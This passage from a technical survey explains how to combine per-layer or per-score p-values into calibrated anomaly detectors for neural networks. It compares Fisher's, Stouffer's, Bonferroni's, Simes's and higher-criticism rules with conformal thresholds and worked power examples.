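With 999 photographs in the second set and a 5% level, the detector flags a new photograph if at most 49 of the 999 have an F at least as large. If the layers are independent, this cutoff will be close to the textbook threshold of 18.3. If every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.5, it will be close to the 24.6 from Brown's method, but this approach doesn't require estimating the correlations. With a cutoff near 24.6, the detector flags photograph B (F = 28.3) but not photograph C (F = 20.0).

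The proof is the same as for a single conformal p-value. With the network and the first set fixed, F is a fixed function of the photograph. If the photographs in the second set and a new normal photograph are exchangeable, their values of F are exchangeable too. Correlation between layers changes the distribution of F, but in the same way for held-out and new normal photographs.

This argument doesn't require the first-stage p-values to be valid, so Haroush and colleagues use the plentiful training images to learn how channels and layers behave and save the held-out images for the final ranking. Poor first-stage p-values can reduce power, but they can't raise the false alarm rate above α.

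The proof fails if the designer uses the same photographs for both stages. Suppose the designer has only 19 photographs and combines p-values by taking the smallest. Ranking one of the 19 against the whole set includes comparing it with itself, so its p-value at any layer is at least 2/20. A new photograph that outscores all 19 at some layer gets 1/20 there, which is lower than every combined value in the set and triggers an alarm at the 5% level. If the layers are independent, this happens to 1 − 0.95^5 = 23% of normal photographs. The error shrinks as the set grows, and with 999 photographs the false alarm rate is about 5.2%.

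A designer who can't spare a second set can restore the guarantee by treating all the photographs alike. The detector adds the new photograph to the 19, ranks all 20 against one another at every layer, and computes 20 combined values. These values are exchangeable, so the new photograph has the most extreme one with probability at most 1/20. However, the detector must repeat the whole calculation for every new photograph.

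### Thresholds that hold for the calibration set in hand

Magesh and colleagues get a guarantee from a single calibration set. They sort the K conformal p-values and raise an alarm if, for at least one rank i,

p(i) ≤ αi/(C(K) × K), where C(K) = (1 + ε)H_K

The harmonic number H_K allows for any dependence between the scores, and the factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. If the calibration set is large enough, their theorem guarantees a false alarm rate of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set.

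The proof extends the argument for the harmonic correction. Let α_j be the threshold at rank j, and let r_ij be the probability, given the calibration set, that a normal input's p-value for score i is at most α_j.

1. As in that argument, score i's share of a false alarm is at most 1/j if its p-value lies between α_(j−1) and α_j.
2. Adding up these shares over all ranks, score i contributes at most r_i1/(1 × 2) + r_i2/(2 × 3) + ... + r_i(K−1)/((K − 1) × K) + r_iK/K.
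3. Each r_ij varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with a mean of at most α_j. With a large enough set, all K² of them are at most (1 + ε)α_j with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Since (1 + ε)α_j equals αj/(K × H_K), score i then contributes at most α/(K × H_K) × (1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K + 1) = α/K. The K scores together contribute at most α.

For 11 scores, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, H₁₁ is 3.02 and C(11) is 6.04. The first threshold is 0.1/(6.04 × 11), or about 0.0015, and the thresholds rise in equal steps to 0.0166 at rank 11. A single extreme score can trigger an alarm only if there are at least 664 calibration inputs. The theorem's condition requires many more, about 10,600 for 90% confidence (δ = 0.1). With the 5,000 images that Magesh and colleagues used, ε would have to be about 2, which lowers the first threshold to 0.001.

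They also give a Bonferroni version, which flags an input if any p-value is at most α/((1 + ε)K). In the same example, this threshold is 0.0045, three times the first threshold above, and about 2,000 calibration inputs are enough. The harmonic version is more lenient only from rank 4 up, when at least four scores have p-values of about 0.006 or less.

The table compares the harmonic thresholds with ranking the combined value, for a designer with 5,000 normal inputs and 11 scores who wants 90% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 10%.

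| | Rank the combined value | Harmonic thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the 5,000 inputs | 2,500 for each stage | One calibration set |
| Setting | Flag at a final p-value of 0.092 or less | ε of about 2 |
| Average false alarm rate | About 9.2% | At most 3.3%, and about 1.1% or less under positive dependence |
| Output | An alarm | An alarm and a list of rejected scores |

A detector that runs at a 1% false alarm rate when the operator would tolerate 10% loses power. Ranking the combined value is therefore usually better for an alarm, while the harmonic thresholds suit an operator who also wants the list.

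In tests on two networks and two datasets, Magesh and colleagues measured false alarm rates below α every time. One rate was close to α, which is surprising given how much slack the thresholds leave. This may be because they took their calibration images from the training data.

### Only the ranking of inputs still matters

Once the designer sets the threshold from held-out inputs, a rule's textbook distribution has no effect on which inputs it flags. Any two rules that rank inputs in the same order flag the same ones. The product of the p-values, their geometric mean, Fisher's F and Brown's corrected version therefore all become the same detector. Stouffer's rule is also the same detector with or without the correction for correlation, Bonferroni's rule is the same as Tippett's, and Simes's is the same as Hommel's.

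Fisher's and Stouffer's rules still rank photograph B as more abnormal than A, while Simes's and Bonferroni's do the opposite, and no choice of threshold can make these rankings agree. Changing the weights in Stouffer's rule also changes its ranking. Dependence between layers still affects power, because a second layer that mostly repeats the first adds little evidence.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) already work this way in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, though they describe their method as a multiple test. They combine four scores to predict whether a language model will answer a prompt wrongly. They keep the rising thresholds but replace α/C(K) with a coefficient chosen by experiment to give 10% false alarms. This is equivalent to ranking prompts by their Simes p-value and setting the cutoff empirically, so the factor C(K) drops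 out. They acknowledge that their 1,000 calibration prompts were too few for the theorem, which needs about 1,670 with four scores, ε = 1 and 90% confidence.

### Check the detector on fresh normal inputs

The guarantee depends on assumptions that can fail unnoticed, so the designer should measure the false alarm rate on a third set of normal inputs. If a detector with a 5% target flags 62 of 1,000 normal photographs in this set, the measured rate is 6.2%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8% to 7.9%, so the result is compatible with the target. With 10,000 photographs, the interval would be less than a third as wide. Even if the detector flags nothing, the designer needs at least 59 photographs to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

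This interval applies only to the detector with its current calibration set, and the true false alarm rate varies from one set to another. To test this, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, formed 53 calibration sets of 10,000 photographs each from about 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They measured each set's false alarm rate on the remaining photographs, at a 10% level. The rates varied as the Beta distribution predicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. They point out that published benchmark results also rest on finite samples and so can be too optimistic.

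The designer must not adjust the threshold to improve the test result. Doing so turns the test set into calibration data, and the next check then needs new photographs.

The p-values at each layer should also be checked. On fresh normal photographs, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 12% of the photographs have a p-value of 0.05 or less at layer 3, that layer is miscalibrated. The final ranking can hide this fault because it corrects the overall false alarm rate but leaves layer 3 with too much influence on the alarms.

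Standard tests of uniformity reject too often here, because they assume independent p-values and all the conformal p-values at a layer share one calibration set. If the calibration and test sets are equally large, the deviations from uniformity are about 1.4 times as large as for independent p-values. Bates and colleagues show the same effect in Fisher's test when it combines the p-values of many inputs instead of many layers. At a 5% level, the test wrongly rejects a batch of normal inputs about 20.5% of the time if the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set. A two-sample test that compares the calibration scores with the test scores avoids the problem.

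Both checks need repeating whenever the normal data change, for example because of a new camera or supplier, and whenever the network is retrained. Retraining changes every score, so the old calibration values no longer apply even if the photographs look the same.

### When normal inputs shift

Suppose new lighting raises the z-value of every layer by 0.5 on normal photographs. The false alarm rate of a single layer rises from 5% to 12.6%. When five independent layers are combined, the overall false alarm rate rises from 5% to 30% for Stouffer's rule and to 16% for a rule based on the smallest p-value. Rules that add up weak evidence from many layers also add up a harmless shift that affects every layer.

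An alarm rate can rise because there are more defects or because normal photographs have changed. The operator has to inspect some of the flagged photographs to find out which. If they are normal, the designer needs a new calibration set from recent production.

Filling that set only with photographs that passed the detector would raise the false alarm rate. The old threshold removed the most unusual 5% of normal photographs, so a new threshold that flags 5% of the rest flags 9.75% of all normal photographs. Repeating the procedure once more raises the rate to 14.3%.

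Adding normal inputs from another dataset also breaks exchangeability. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli merged prompts from two question-answering datasets to get 3,000 calibration prompts, and detection improved modestly in most cases. But a prompt from one dataset is not exchangeable with prompts from a mixture of both. Because they set the coefficient by experiment, their results don't show whether the theoretical false alarm guarantee would have held.

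### Abnormal inputs in the calibration set

Unnoticed defects in the calibration set reduce detection most at strict levels. With 1,000 calibration photographs and a 1% level, a new photograph must rank above all but nine of them to trigger an alarm. If the set contains 30 obvious defects, they take the top 30 places, and the detector will miss most new defects of the same kind.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* measures this effect using small photographs as normal images and images from six other collections as abnormal ones. The table gives the averages for a 1% target when 3% of the calibration images were abnormal.

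| Treatment of the calibration set | False alarm rate | Power relative to no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Remove every abnormal image (needs perfect labels) | 1.0% | 1.55 |
| Remove the 3% of images with the highest scores | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| Label the 50 highest-scoring images and remove only the abnormal ones | 1.0% | 1.52 |

Removing the highest scores without looking at the images allows nearly three times as many false alarms as intended, which is the only reason it appears to give the most power. Labelling 50 images recovers almost all the power that perfect labels would give. Choosing 50 images at random and calibrating on the normal ones among them detects nothing at this level, because no p-value can then be below 1/51, or about 2%.

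### Turns of one conversation

If the inputs in a calibration set come in groups, the measured false alarm rate can be much less precise than the size of the set suggests. Suppose a designer calibrates a chatbot monitor on 2,000 turns from 40 conversations of 50 turns each, and false alarms on any two turns in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1. By the variance formula for correlated sums, the variance of the measured false alarm rate is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large as for independent turns, so the 2,000 turns give about the same precision as 340 independent ones.

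Ignoring dependence between turns can make chance associations look significant. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) tested 113 associations between turn-level measurements and labels in 202 conversations between people and language models. When the analysis treated turns as independent, 65 associations passed a BH screen, but 30 of them were no longer significant once it accounted for dependence, partly by resampling whole conversations. In simulations, the test that assumed independence found an association in up to 70.6% of cases where none existed. The size of the problem depends on the data. All 202 conversations came from four users, and on three public dialogue collections the share of findings that lost significance was 0%, 0% and 5.3%.

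The simplest fix for an alarm is to calibrate its threshold on whole conversations. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor that receives a safety signal at each step of a model's output and raises an alarm when the signal first falls below a threshold. A false alarm is a safe output that triggers the monitor at any step. Each output therefore contributes one number, its lowest signal, so dependence between its steps doesn't invalidate the calibration.

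They control false alarms on average by, in effect, applying the conformal p-value rule to the lowest signal. They also offer a stricter threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within its target with high probability over calibration sets. Both thresholds met their targets in experiments on mathematical reasoning and harmful requests.

### Picking the best of five rules

A designer may try all five rules and keep the one that performs best. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) warns that choosing among detection models in this way can inflate the error rate unless the method accounts for the choice. The easiest solution is to choose the rule on separate development data before using the calibration set. The choice then doesn't depend on the calibration data, so the proof applies unchanged.

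If there is no data to spare, the choice can be made part of the score. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) does this for prediction sets, which are sets of answers designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. It includes the new input in the data used for choosing, so the choice treats all inputs alike and they remain exchangeable.

Choosing a rule separately for each photograph is more dangerous, because it amounts to flagging a photograph whenever any rule flags it. Simes's rule already flags every photograph that Bonferroni's rule or BH flags, so only Fisher's, Stouffer's and Simes's rules affect the combined false alarm rate. If each of the three has a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can be as high as 15%.

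The repair is to calibrate the minimum:

1. Use the first set of normal photographs to convert each rule's combined value to a p-value.
2. For each photograph in the second set, record the smallest of the three p-values.
3. Do the same for a new photograph, and flag it if its minimum is among the lowest 5%, using the conformal p-value formula with small values as the extreme ones.

If the first-stage p-values are accurate, the resulting cutoff for the minimum lies between 1.7%, when the three rules never raise false alarms on the same photographs, and 5%, when they always do. Running each rule at 1.7% would also be safe, but it would lose power whenever their false alarms overlap.

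## Choose the rule by the pattern of evidence expected

Once all the rules have the same false alarm rate, the choice between them depends on which abnormal inputs they detect, and no rule detects the most in every case. Allan Birnbaum established this in 1954, as Cousins recounts. His minimal requirement was that if a rule rejects the global null for one set of p-values, it must also reject it when some of them are lower and none are higher. He found that no further reasonable criterion could narrow the choice, because every rule that meets this requirement is the best one against some distribution of abnormal p-values.

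This explains why reviewers have disagreed sharply. In 1978, Rosenthal recommended Stouffer's rule as the most serviceable under the widest range of conditions, while Koziol and Perlman found it hard to recommend "in any circumstance". Koziol and Perlman had studied chi-squared statistics, and every review has to choose which alternatives to test.

### The pattern each rule detects best

We can use the Neyman-Pearson lemma to find out what a rule is best for. Suppose we know the distribution of the scores for normal and abnormal inputs. The *likelihood ratio* of an input is the probability density of its scores under the abnormal distribution, divided by their density under the normal one. According to the lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest ratios gives the most power at any false alarm rate. A rule is therefore optimal against any abnormal distribution whose likelihood ratio ranks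 inputs in the same order as the rule. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* works this out for the classical rules, assuming independent scores.

**Stouffer.** Suppose an abnormal input raises every z-value by the same amount μ. The likelihood ratio for one score is exp(μz − μ²/2). The product over K scores is exp(μ × (z₁ + ... + z_K) − Kμ²/2), which rises with the sum of the z-values. Stouffer's rule is therefore the most powerful test for equal shifts, whatever the size of μ.

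**Fisher.** Fisher's rule is optimal when each abnormal p-value has density a × p^(a−1), with a between 0 and 1, because the product of K such densities rises as the product of the p-values falls. This is the Beta(a, 1) distribution, which has many more values near zero than a uniform one. Scores with exponential tails can produce this pattern. If normal scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the p-value of a score t is e^(−t), and Fisher's statistic is twice the sum of the scores. Abnormal scores that are exponential with a larger mean 1/a then have Beta(a, 1) p-values.

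**Bonferroni.** Deciding by the smallest p-value is exactly optimal only against an odd pattern, in which one p-value is surprisingly small and the others are spread evenly between it and 1. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* concludes that the rule is very difficult to justify in practice. But nearly the same rule follows from a more natural pattern, in which one score is shifted by μ and could be any of the K. The likelihood ratio is then the average of exp(μzᵢ − μ²/2) over all the scores. With μ = 4, the term for a z-value of 4 is 2,981 and the term for a z-value of 1 is 0.02, so the largest z-value almost entirely determines the result.

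As a rule of thumb, the same paper suggests Fisher's rule for positive-valued data that are larger when something is wrong, and Stouffer's for roughly normal data. Distance to the nearest training image is positive-valued, which is a reason to prefer Fisher's rule for many detectors.

### Power with ten scores

Suppose a detector combines ten independent scores at a 5% false alarm rate, and each score follows a standard bell curve on normal inputs. The table shows each rule's power against three kinds of abnormal input.

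| Abnormal input | Fisher | Stouffer | Bonferroni | Simes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score shifted by 4 | 78% | 35% | 93% | 93% |
| Three scores shifted by 2 | 78% | 60% | 64% | 66% |
| All ten scores shifted by 1 | 90% | 94% | 45% | 48% |

With ten scores, a shift of 4 in one score moves Stouffer's combined z-value by 4/√10 = 1.26, below the threshold of 1.645. A shift of 1 in all ten moves it by 10/√10 = 3.16. Bonferroni's rule is met when at least one z-value exceeds 2.576. A score shifted by 4 exceeds this 92% of the time. A score shifted by 1 does so 6% of the time, and if all ten are shifted by 1, the chance that at least one does is 45%.

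Simes's rule gains only three percentage points over Bonferroni's when all ten scores are shifted. Its later cutoffs are looser, but meeting them requires several p-values at or below 0.05, and a score shifted by 1 gives such a p-value only about a quarter of the time. Fisher's rule is never the worst of the four here. It is the best when the evidence is in three of the scores, because a very small p-value adds a lot to its statistic and several fairly small ones also add up.

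### What Fisher's asymptotic optimality means

Littell and Folks gave a theoretical reason for preferring Fisher's rule in the early 1970s. They measured how fast a combined p-value shrinks as the evidence grows. If each score comes from n observations, its p-value typically shrinks like e^(−nc/2), where c is a constant called the *exact slope*. A score with no evidence has a slope of zero. The approximate slopes of the combined p-values follow from the formulas:

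- Fisher's rule multiplies the p-values, so the slopes add up to c₁ + ... + c_K.
- Bonferroni's rule keeps only the smallest p-value, so its slope is the largest of the cᵢ. The factor K has no effect in the limit.
- Stouffer's rule adds z-values, each of which grows like √(ncᵢ). Its slope is (√c₁ + ... + √c_K)²/K, which equals Fisher's only if all the slopes are equal.

Littell and Folks proved that no combination rule can have a larger slope than Fisher's, a property called *Bahadur optimality*. When only one of ten scores is informative, Fisher's and Bonferroni's rules have the same slope, and Stouffer's has a tenth of it. When all ten are equally informative, Fisher's and Stouffer's rules have ten times the slope of Bonferroni's.

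By this measure no rule does better than Fisher's, yet in the table it detects 78% of the inputs with one shifted score while Bonferroni's detects 93%. The nine uninformative scores add noise to Fisher's statistic and raise its threshold. This effect becomes negligible as the evidence grows without limit, but it matters at a shift of 4. Westberg (1985), whom Cousins quotes, warned that the asymptotic result does not apply to finite samples. Several modified versions of Fisher's rule are also optimal by this measure.

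### How uninformative scores dilute the evidence

The table shows the effect of including every available score when an abnormal input shifts one score by 4 and the others are independent and uninformative.

| Total number of scores | Fisher | Stouffer | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 90% | 56% | 95% |
| 10 | 78% | 35% | 93% |
| 50 | 37% | 14% | 83% |

When only one score is informative, Stouffer's rule divides its z-value by √K, whereas Bonferroni's rule only raises the cutoff, from 1.645 for one score to 3.09 for 50. Fisher's rule falls between the two because most uninformative p-values add little to its statistic, although their combined noise grows with K.

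*Powerful p-value combination methods to detect incomplete association* found the same difference between Fisher's and Stouffer's rules in simulated t-tests. All the methods had similar power when the simulation combined two, four or eight p-values that were all informative. As the simulation added p-values from tests with no effect, Stouffer's rule lost power rapidly, with or without weights, while Fisher's rule lost power slowly.

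### Shifts in opposite directions

Scores that an abnormal input lowers can cancel the evidence from scores it raises, which is worse than diluting it. In the example from Magesh and colleagues, shifts of 1 and −1 cancel in the sum. Shifts of 3 and −3 also cancel, so a test on the sum still detects only 5% of these inputs, while Simes's rule detects 85%.

Magesh and colleagues give a lower bound on power that explains the difference. For two scores, their BH-based test has at least the power of either score tested alone at half the level, however far the other score falls. Fisher's rule has some of the same protection, because a p-value near 1 adds almost nothing to its statistic without reducing it. The rule detects 11% of inputs with shifts of 1 and −1, and nearly three quarters of those with shifts of 3 and −3.

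If a low score can itself indicate abnormality, the designer can use two-sided p-values or sum the squared z-values. With two scores, the sum of squares detects 23% of inputs whether the shifts are 1 and −1 or both 1. The plain sum detects 41% when both shifts are 1. Ignoring direction therefore prevents opposite shifts from cancelling but loses power when all the scores rise.

### Sparse signals among very many scores

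Some detectors produce thousands of scores for one input, such as one per channel or one per word of a text. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies which signals can be detected in this case. It assumes K independent normal scores, of which a fraction K^(−β) are shifted by μ = √(2r ln K). A larger β means a sparser signal, and a larger r means a stronger one. With 10,000 scores and β = 0.6, about 40 are shifted.

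Rough estimates show where sums and minimums fail.

1. The shifted scores raise the sum by about K^(1−β) × μ, while its standard deviation is √K. If β is above 1/2, the increase becomes negligible compared with the noise as K grows. Donoho and Jin prove that Fisher's rule also fails in this range for any shift up to √(2 ln K).
2. The largest of K normal scores is about √(2 ln K). The largest of the K^(1−β) shifted scores is about μ + √(2(1 − β) ln K). The smallest p-value reveals the signal if the second number is larger, which happens when r is above (1 − √(1−β))².

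Sums therefore suit dense signals, and the minimum suits very sparse ones. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares the two when only one of K scores is shifted. A test on the sum of squares needs a shift that grows like K^(1/4), while the minimum needs only about √(2 ln K). With a million scores, these formulas give 32 and 5.3. With ten scores they give 1.8 and 2.1, but the formulas describe growth rates, so they can't be used to choose a rule for a small detector.

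For β between 1/2 and 3/4, a better test exists than either the sum or the minimum. John Tukey described the idea in class notes in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests, is pleased to find 11 significant at the 5% level, and then learns that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the difference between the observed and expected numbers in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin's *higher criticism* does this at many cutoffs and takes the largest result:

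HC = the largest of √K × (i/K − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i))), over ranks i

In this middle range, higher criticism succeeds whenever r is above β − 1/2, and Donoho and Jin show that no test can do better. With β = 0.6, r must be above 0.10 for higher criticism and above 0.135 for the minimum. For a million scores, these thresholds are shifts of 1.66 and 1.93. BH, and therefore Simes's rule, requires the same signal strength as the minimum throughout. At β = 3/4 and above, the minimum is as good as higher criticism.

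The advantage comes from moderately small p-values. With a shift of 1.66, the most extreme of a million scores is rarely a shifted one. But enough shifted scores exceed 3.3, twice the shift, to make the count above that threshold noticeably higher than expected by chance. If r is below 1/4, the best threshold is twice the shift, where scores of both kinds are rare but the shifted ones are relatively more frequent.

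#### Higher criticism with a realistic number of scores

For the three photographs from the production line, which have five p-values each, higher criticism over all five ranks is 6.9 for A, 6.7 for B and 6.4 for C. If the layers are independent, a normal photograph exceeds 5 only about 4% of the time, so higher criticism flags all three. The result depends on which ranks the designer includes. Donoho and Jin often use only the smaller half of the p-values, which lowers B's value to 3.6, too low for an alarm.

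The statistic is also sensitive to the smallest p-value. On normal inputs, the rank 1 term alone exceeds a large t with probability about 1/t², so very large values are fairly common. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend leaving out p-values below 1/K in samples of moderate size. They also warn that the theory's benefits can require an enormous number of scores when the signal is barely detectable.

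Arias-Castro and Wang (2015), in *The Sparse Poisson Means Model*, studied counts instead of normal scores. In their simulations with 10,000 counts and a dense signal, Fisher's rule and the closely related chi-squared test had the most power, higher criticism was close behind, and Bonferroni's rule performed poorly. They also prove that if the expected counts are small compared with ln K, Bonferroni's rule is optimal for sparse signals, so higher criticism cannot improve on it. The best rule therefore depends on the distribution of the scores as well as on how many are abnormal.

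Detecting a language model's watermark is a practical case with many scores per input. A watermark subtly changes how the model chooses its words, so each word, or token, carries a little evidence of the text's origin. Human editing removes the evidence from some tokens and leaves a sparse signal. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) analyses a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) still carries the watermark and the model's uncertainty about the next token shrinks like n^(−q). Detection is possible if q + 2p is below 1, but rules that add up the token scores only work if q + p is below 1/2. With q = 0.4, the best possible test works for any p below 0.3, while sums fail above 0.1. A truncated test related to higher criticism reaches the optimal limit and does not require p or q as inputs.

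### Fisher's rule with the large p-values removed

With five to fifty scores, a simpler way to handle sparse evidence is to leave the larger p-values out of Fisher's product. The *truncated product*, which Zaykin and co-workers proposed in 2002, multiplies only the p-values at or below a fixed cutoff τ. For independent scores, the combined p-value can be calculated using the binomial distribution of the number of normal p-values at or below τ.

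Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2018), in *TFisher Tests*, recommend *soft thresholding* instead, which divides each remaining p-value by τ before multiplying. A p-value just below τ then contributes almost nothing. The difference shows up in the three photographs, again assuming independent layers:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.086 | 0.0016 | 0.029 |
| Truncated product, τ = 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
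| Soft thresholding, τ = 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.14 | 0.030 |

The truncated product flags all three photographs, but its result for B depends on a p-value of exactly 0.05. If that p-value were 0.051, the rule would exclude it and the combined p-value would jump from 0.027 to 0.14. Soft thresholding has no such jump. It is better than Fisher's rule for A, where the evidence is sparse, and much worse for B, where most of the evidence lies above the cutoff.

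Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. Soft thresholding at 0.05 had a clear advantage when signals were sparse but a clear disadvantage when they were dense. The best τ rose with the share of scores that had a signal and fell as the signals became stronger. It did not simply equal that share or the customary 0.05. When the pattern is unknown, they suggest trying several values, such as 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, taking the smallest combined p-value and correcting for the choice. This omnibus version was often close to the best method in their simulations and never the worst.

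The *adaptive Fisher* method chooses how many p-values to keep. It applies Fisher's rule to the smallest p-value, then to the two smallest, and so on, and uses the most significant result after correcting for the search. Fang, Chang and Tseng (2022), in *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals*, compared it with other versions for 10 to 80 independent scores, using two-sided p-values and a 1% level:

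| Share of scores with a signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 30% | The adaptive and omnibus truncated versions clearly beat Fisher's rule |
| Above about 50% | Fisher's rule beats all the others |

Fang and colleagues then combined the p-values of Fisher's rule and the adaptive version, using a Cauchy combination that caps p-values close to 1. This *Fisher ensemble* had power close to the better of its two components at every share they tried. Adding the smallest p-value as a third component improved detection when only one score had a signal, but greatly reduced power when signals were frequent.

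The paper also applied the methods to real data on ageing in mice, with 8,932 genes measured in 16 tissues. Each gene has one p-value per tissue, much as an image has one per layer. Fisher's rule found 576 age-related genes, the adaptive version found 452 and the ensemble found 598. Genes found only by Fisher's rule tended to change in many tissues, while those found only by the adaptive version tended to change in few. Nobody knows which genes are truly age-related, so the counts do not measure power, but the results agree with the simulations.

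### Correlation reduces the value of agreement

The power figures so far assume independent scores. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ and all K scores shift equally, Stouffer's rule has the same power as it would with K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent scores. At a correlation of 0.5, ten scores are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of scores is equivalent to more than 2. If each score shifts by 1, the power therefore cannot exceed 41%.

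Correlation can instead help when the evidence is sparse. Suppose a harmless shadow in a photograph affects the scores from all ten layers. The detector can estimate the shadow's effect from nine layers and subtract it from the tenth, which makes an oddity there easier to see. For ten scores with a correlation of 0.5, the detector subtracts one eleventh of the sum of all ten z-values from each z-value, then rescales the results to have a variance of 1. The table compares the options at a false alarm rate of 5%, with thresholds corrected for the correlation.

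| Rule | One score shifted by 4 | All ten scores shifted by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 13% | 38% |
| Smallest p-value | 94% | 33% |
| Smallest p-value after subtracting the shared part | 99.8% | 7% |

When all ten scores shift, Stouffer's power falls from 94% to 38%, and its advantage over the smallest p-value almost disappears. Subtracting the shared part makes sparse evidence nearly certain to trigger an alarm, but it removes most of the dense evidence, which looks just like a shadow. Cauchy-type tests are another option, and *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025) finds that their advantage over Bonferroni's rule grows with dependence, especially for dense signals.

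Subtraction requires an estimate of how the scores depend on each other, and errors in it can raise the false alarm rate. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) reports that a chi-squared test using scores based on a small training sample had a false alarm rate of 28%. The paper's method converts each score to a p-value given the scores before it, which removes the dependence, and then pools the results over several orderings. Against a sparse departure from normality, Fisher's rule had a power of 58% and the best pooled versions had 73%. The pooled version that did best there had only 58% against a dense departure of equal total strength. Only the method that averages e-values, which are measures of evidence, was among the top two in both cases. Ranking the combined value against those from separate normal inputs avoids the excess false alarms, although a poor estimate of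 the dependence can still reduce power.

### Weights, when the shift is known

A designer who knows exactly how an abnormal input changes the scores can do better than any of the five rules. Let δ be the list of expected shifts in the z-values and Σ their covariance matrix on normal inputs. If abnormal inputs shift the z-values without changing their covariance, the likelihood ratio rises with the weighted sum w₁z₁ + ... + w_K z_K, where

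w = Σ⁻¹δ

For independent scores, each weight is proportional to the expected shift. In the earlier example with three of ten scores shifted by 2, the best weights are equal for those three and zero for the rest. These weights raise the power to 97%, compared with 78% for Fisher's rule and 60% for unweighted Stouffer.

When scores are correlated, the best weight for one of them can be negative. Suppose two scores have a correlation of 0.5, and an abnormal input raises the first by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The best weights are then in the ratio 2 to −1. The second score contains no direct evidence, but it shares some of its noise with the first, so subtracting half of it from the first cancels some of that noise. At a 5% false alarm rate, this combination detects 75% of abnormal inputs, compared with 64% for the first score alone and 31% for an unweighted sum.

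Designers can also weight Fisher's rule. Good (1955) raised each p-value to its own power before multiplying, and Lancaster (1961) gave each p-value its own number of degrees of freedom. Berk and Cohen (1979) showed that Lancaster's version keeps the Bahadur optimality of Fisher's rule and Good's does not. But in the simulations on uninformative scores, Lancaster's version lost power about as fast as Stouffer's rule, so asymptotic theory was again a poor guide to practice.

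#### Learning the weights from known anomalies

The expected shift is usually unknown, but if the designer has a collection of known defects, logistic regression can learn the weights by predicting from the z-values whether a photograph is normal or defective. If the z-values of both groups are jointly normal with the same covariance, the log odds are a linear function of the z-values with weights Σ⁻¹δ. With enough examples, the regression then approaches the best possible combination for the defects in the collection. Magesh and colleagues note that several earlier detectors also rely on OOD examples, either to train an auxiliary classifier or to tune settings.

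Learned weights do not raise the false alarm rate if the designer sets the threshold on separate normal photographs. They can, however, remove the power to detect defects unlike the known ones. In the example with weights of 2 and −1, if a new defect raises the second score by 2 instead of the first, the combination detects only 0.3% of these defects, while random flagging would catch 5%. The negative weight violates Birnbaum's requirement because a more extreme score at the second layer makes the photograph look more normal.

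Restricting the weights to zero or above prevents this reversal, but the weighted sum can still miss defects in layers that the training defects did not affect. If the training defects affect three of ten independent layers and the new defect affects three others, a sum that uses only the first three detects 5% of the new defects, while unweighted Stouffer would detect 60% and Fisher's rule 78%.

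A designer can compromise by running the learned combination and Fisher's rule at 2.5% each, and flagging a photograph if either raises an alarm. This protects against new defects but loses some power against the known ones. To measure the risk beforehand, the designer can leave out one type of defect at a time, learn the weights from the others and check how many of the omitted defects the detector catches.

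## Compare the rules on neural-network scores

In theory, each rule suits a particular pattern of evidence, but only experiments can show which pattern a network's scores contain. In the image experiments in this section, which date from 2021 to 2024, a network learns to classify one collection of small images, and images from other collections serve as the abnormal inputs. The normal images come from CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles in ten classes), CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) or SVHN (house numbers). Many of the abnormal ones come from LSUN, a collection of scenes, or ImageNet, a collection of objects. Several experiments use a ResNet, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, or a DenseNet, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly.

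Raghuram and colleagues (2020) had already computed nearest-neighbour p-values at each layer and combined them with classical rules. Haroush and colleagues objected that this detector ignored the dependence between layers and so did not output a valid p-value.

### Simes across channels, Fisher across layers

The detector that Haroush and colleagues built uses two of the five rules, at different levels of the network. They call it MaSF, for Max-Simes-Fisher, and it works as follows:

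1. Take the maximum of each channel's feature map and convert it to a two-sided p-value, using training images of the class that the network predicts.
2. Within each layer, combine the channels' p-values with Simes's rule.
3. Treat the result as the layer's p-value, and combine all the layers with Fisher's statistic.
4. Rank that statistic among those of held-out normal images from the predicted class.

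They compared this design with seven variants, which differ in the rule used at each level and in whether they take the maximum or the mean of each channel. The table gives the average power at a 5% false alarm rate over 18 settings (two networks, three normal collections for each network, and three abnormal collections for each normal one).

| Across channels | Across layers | Power with channel maximum | Power with channel mean |
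|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| Fisher | Simes | 90.1% | 80.1% |

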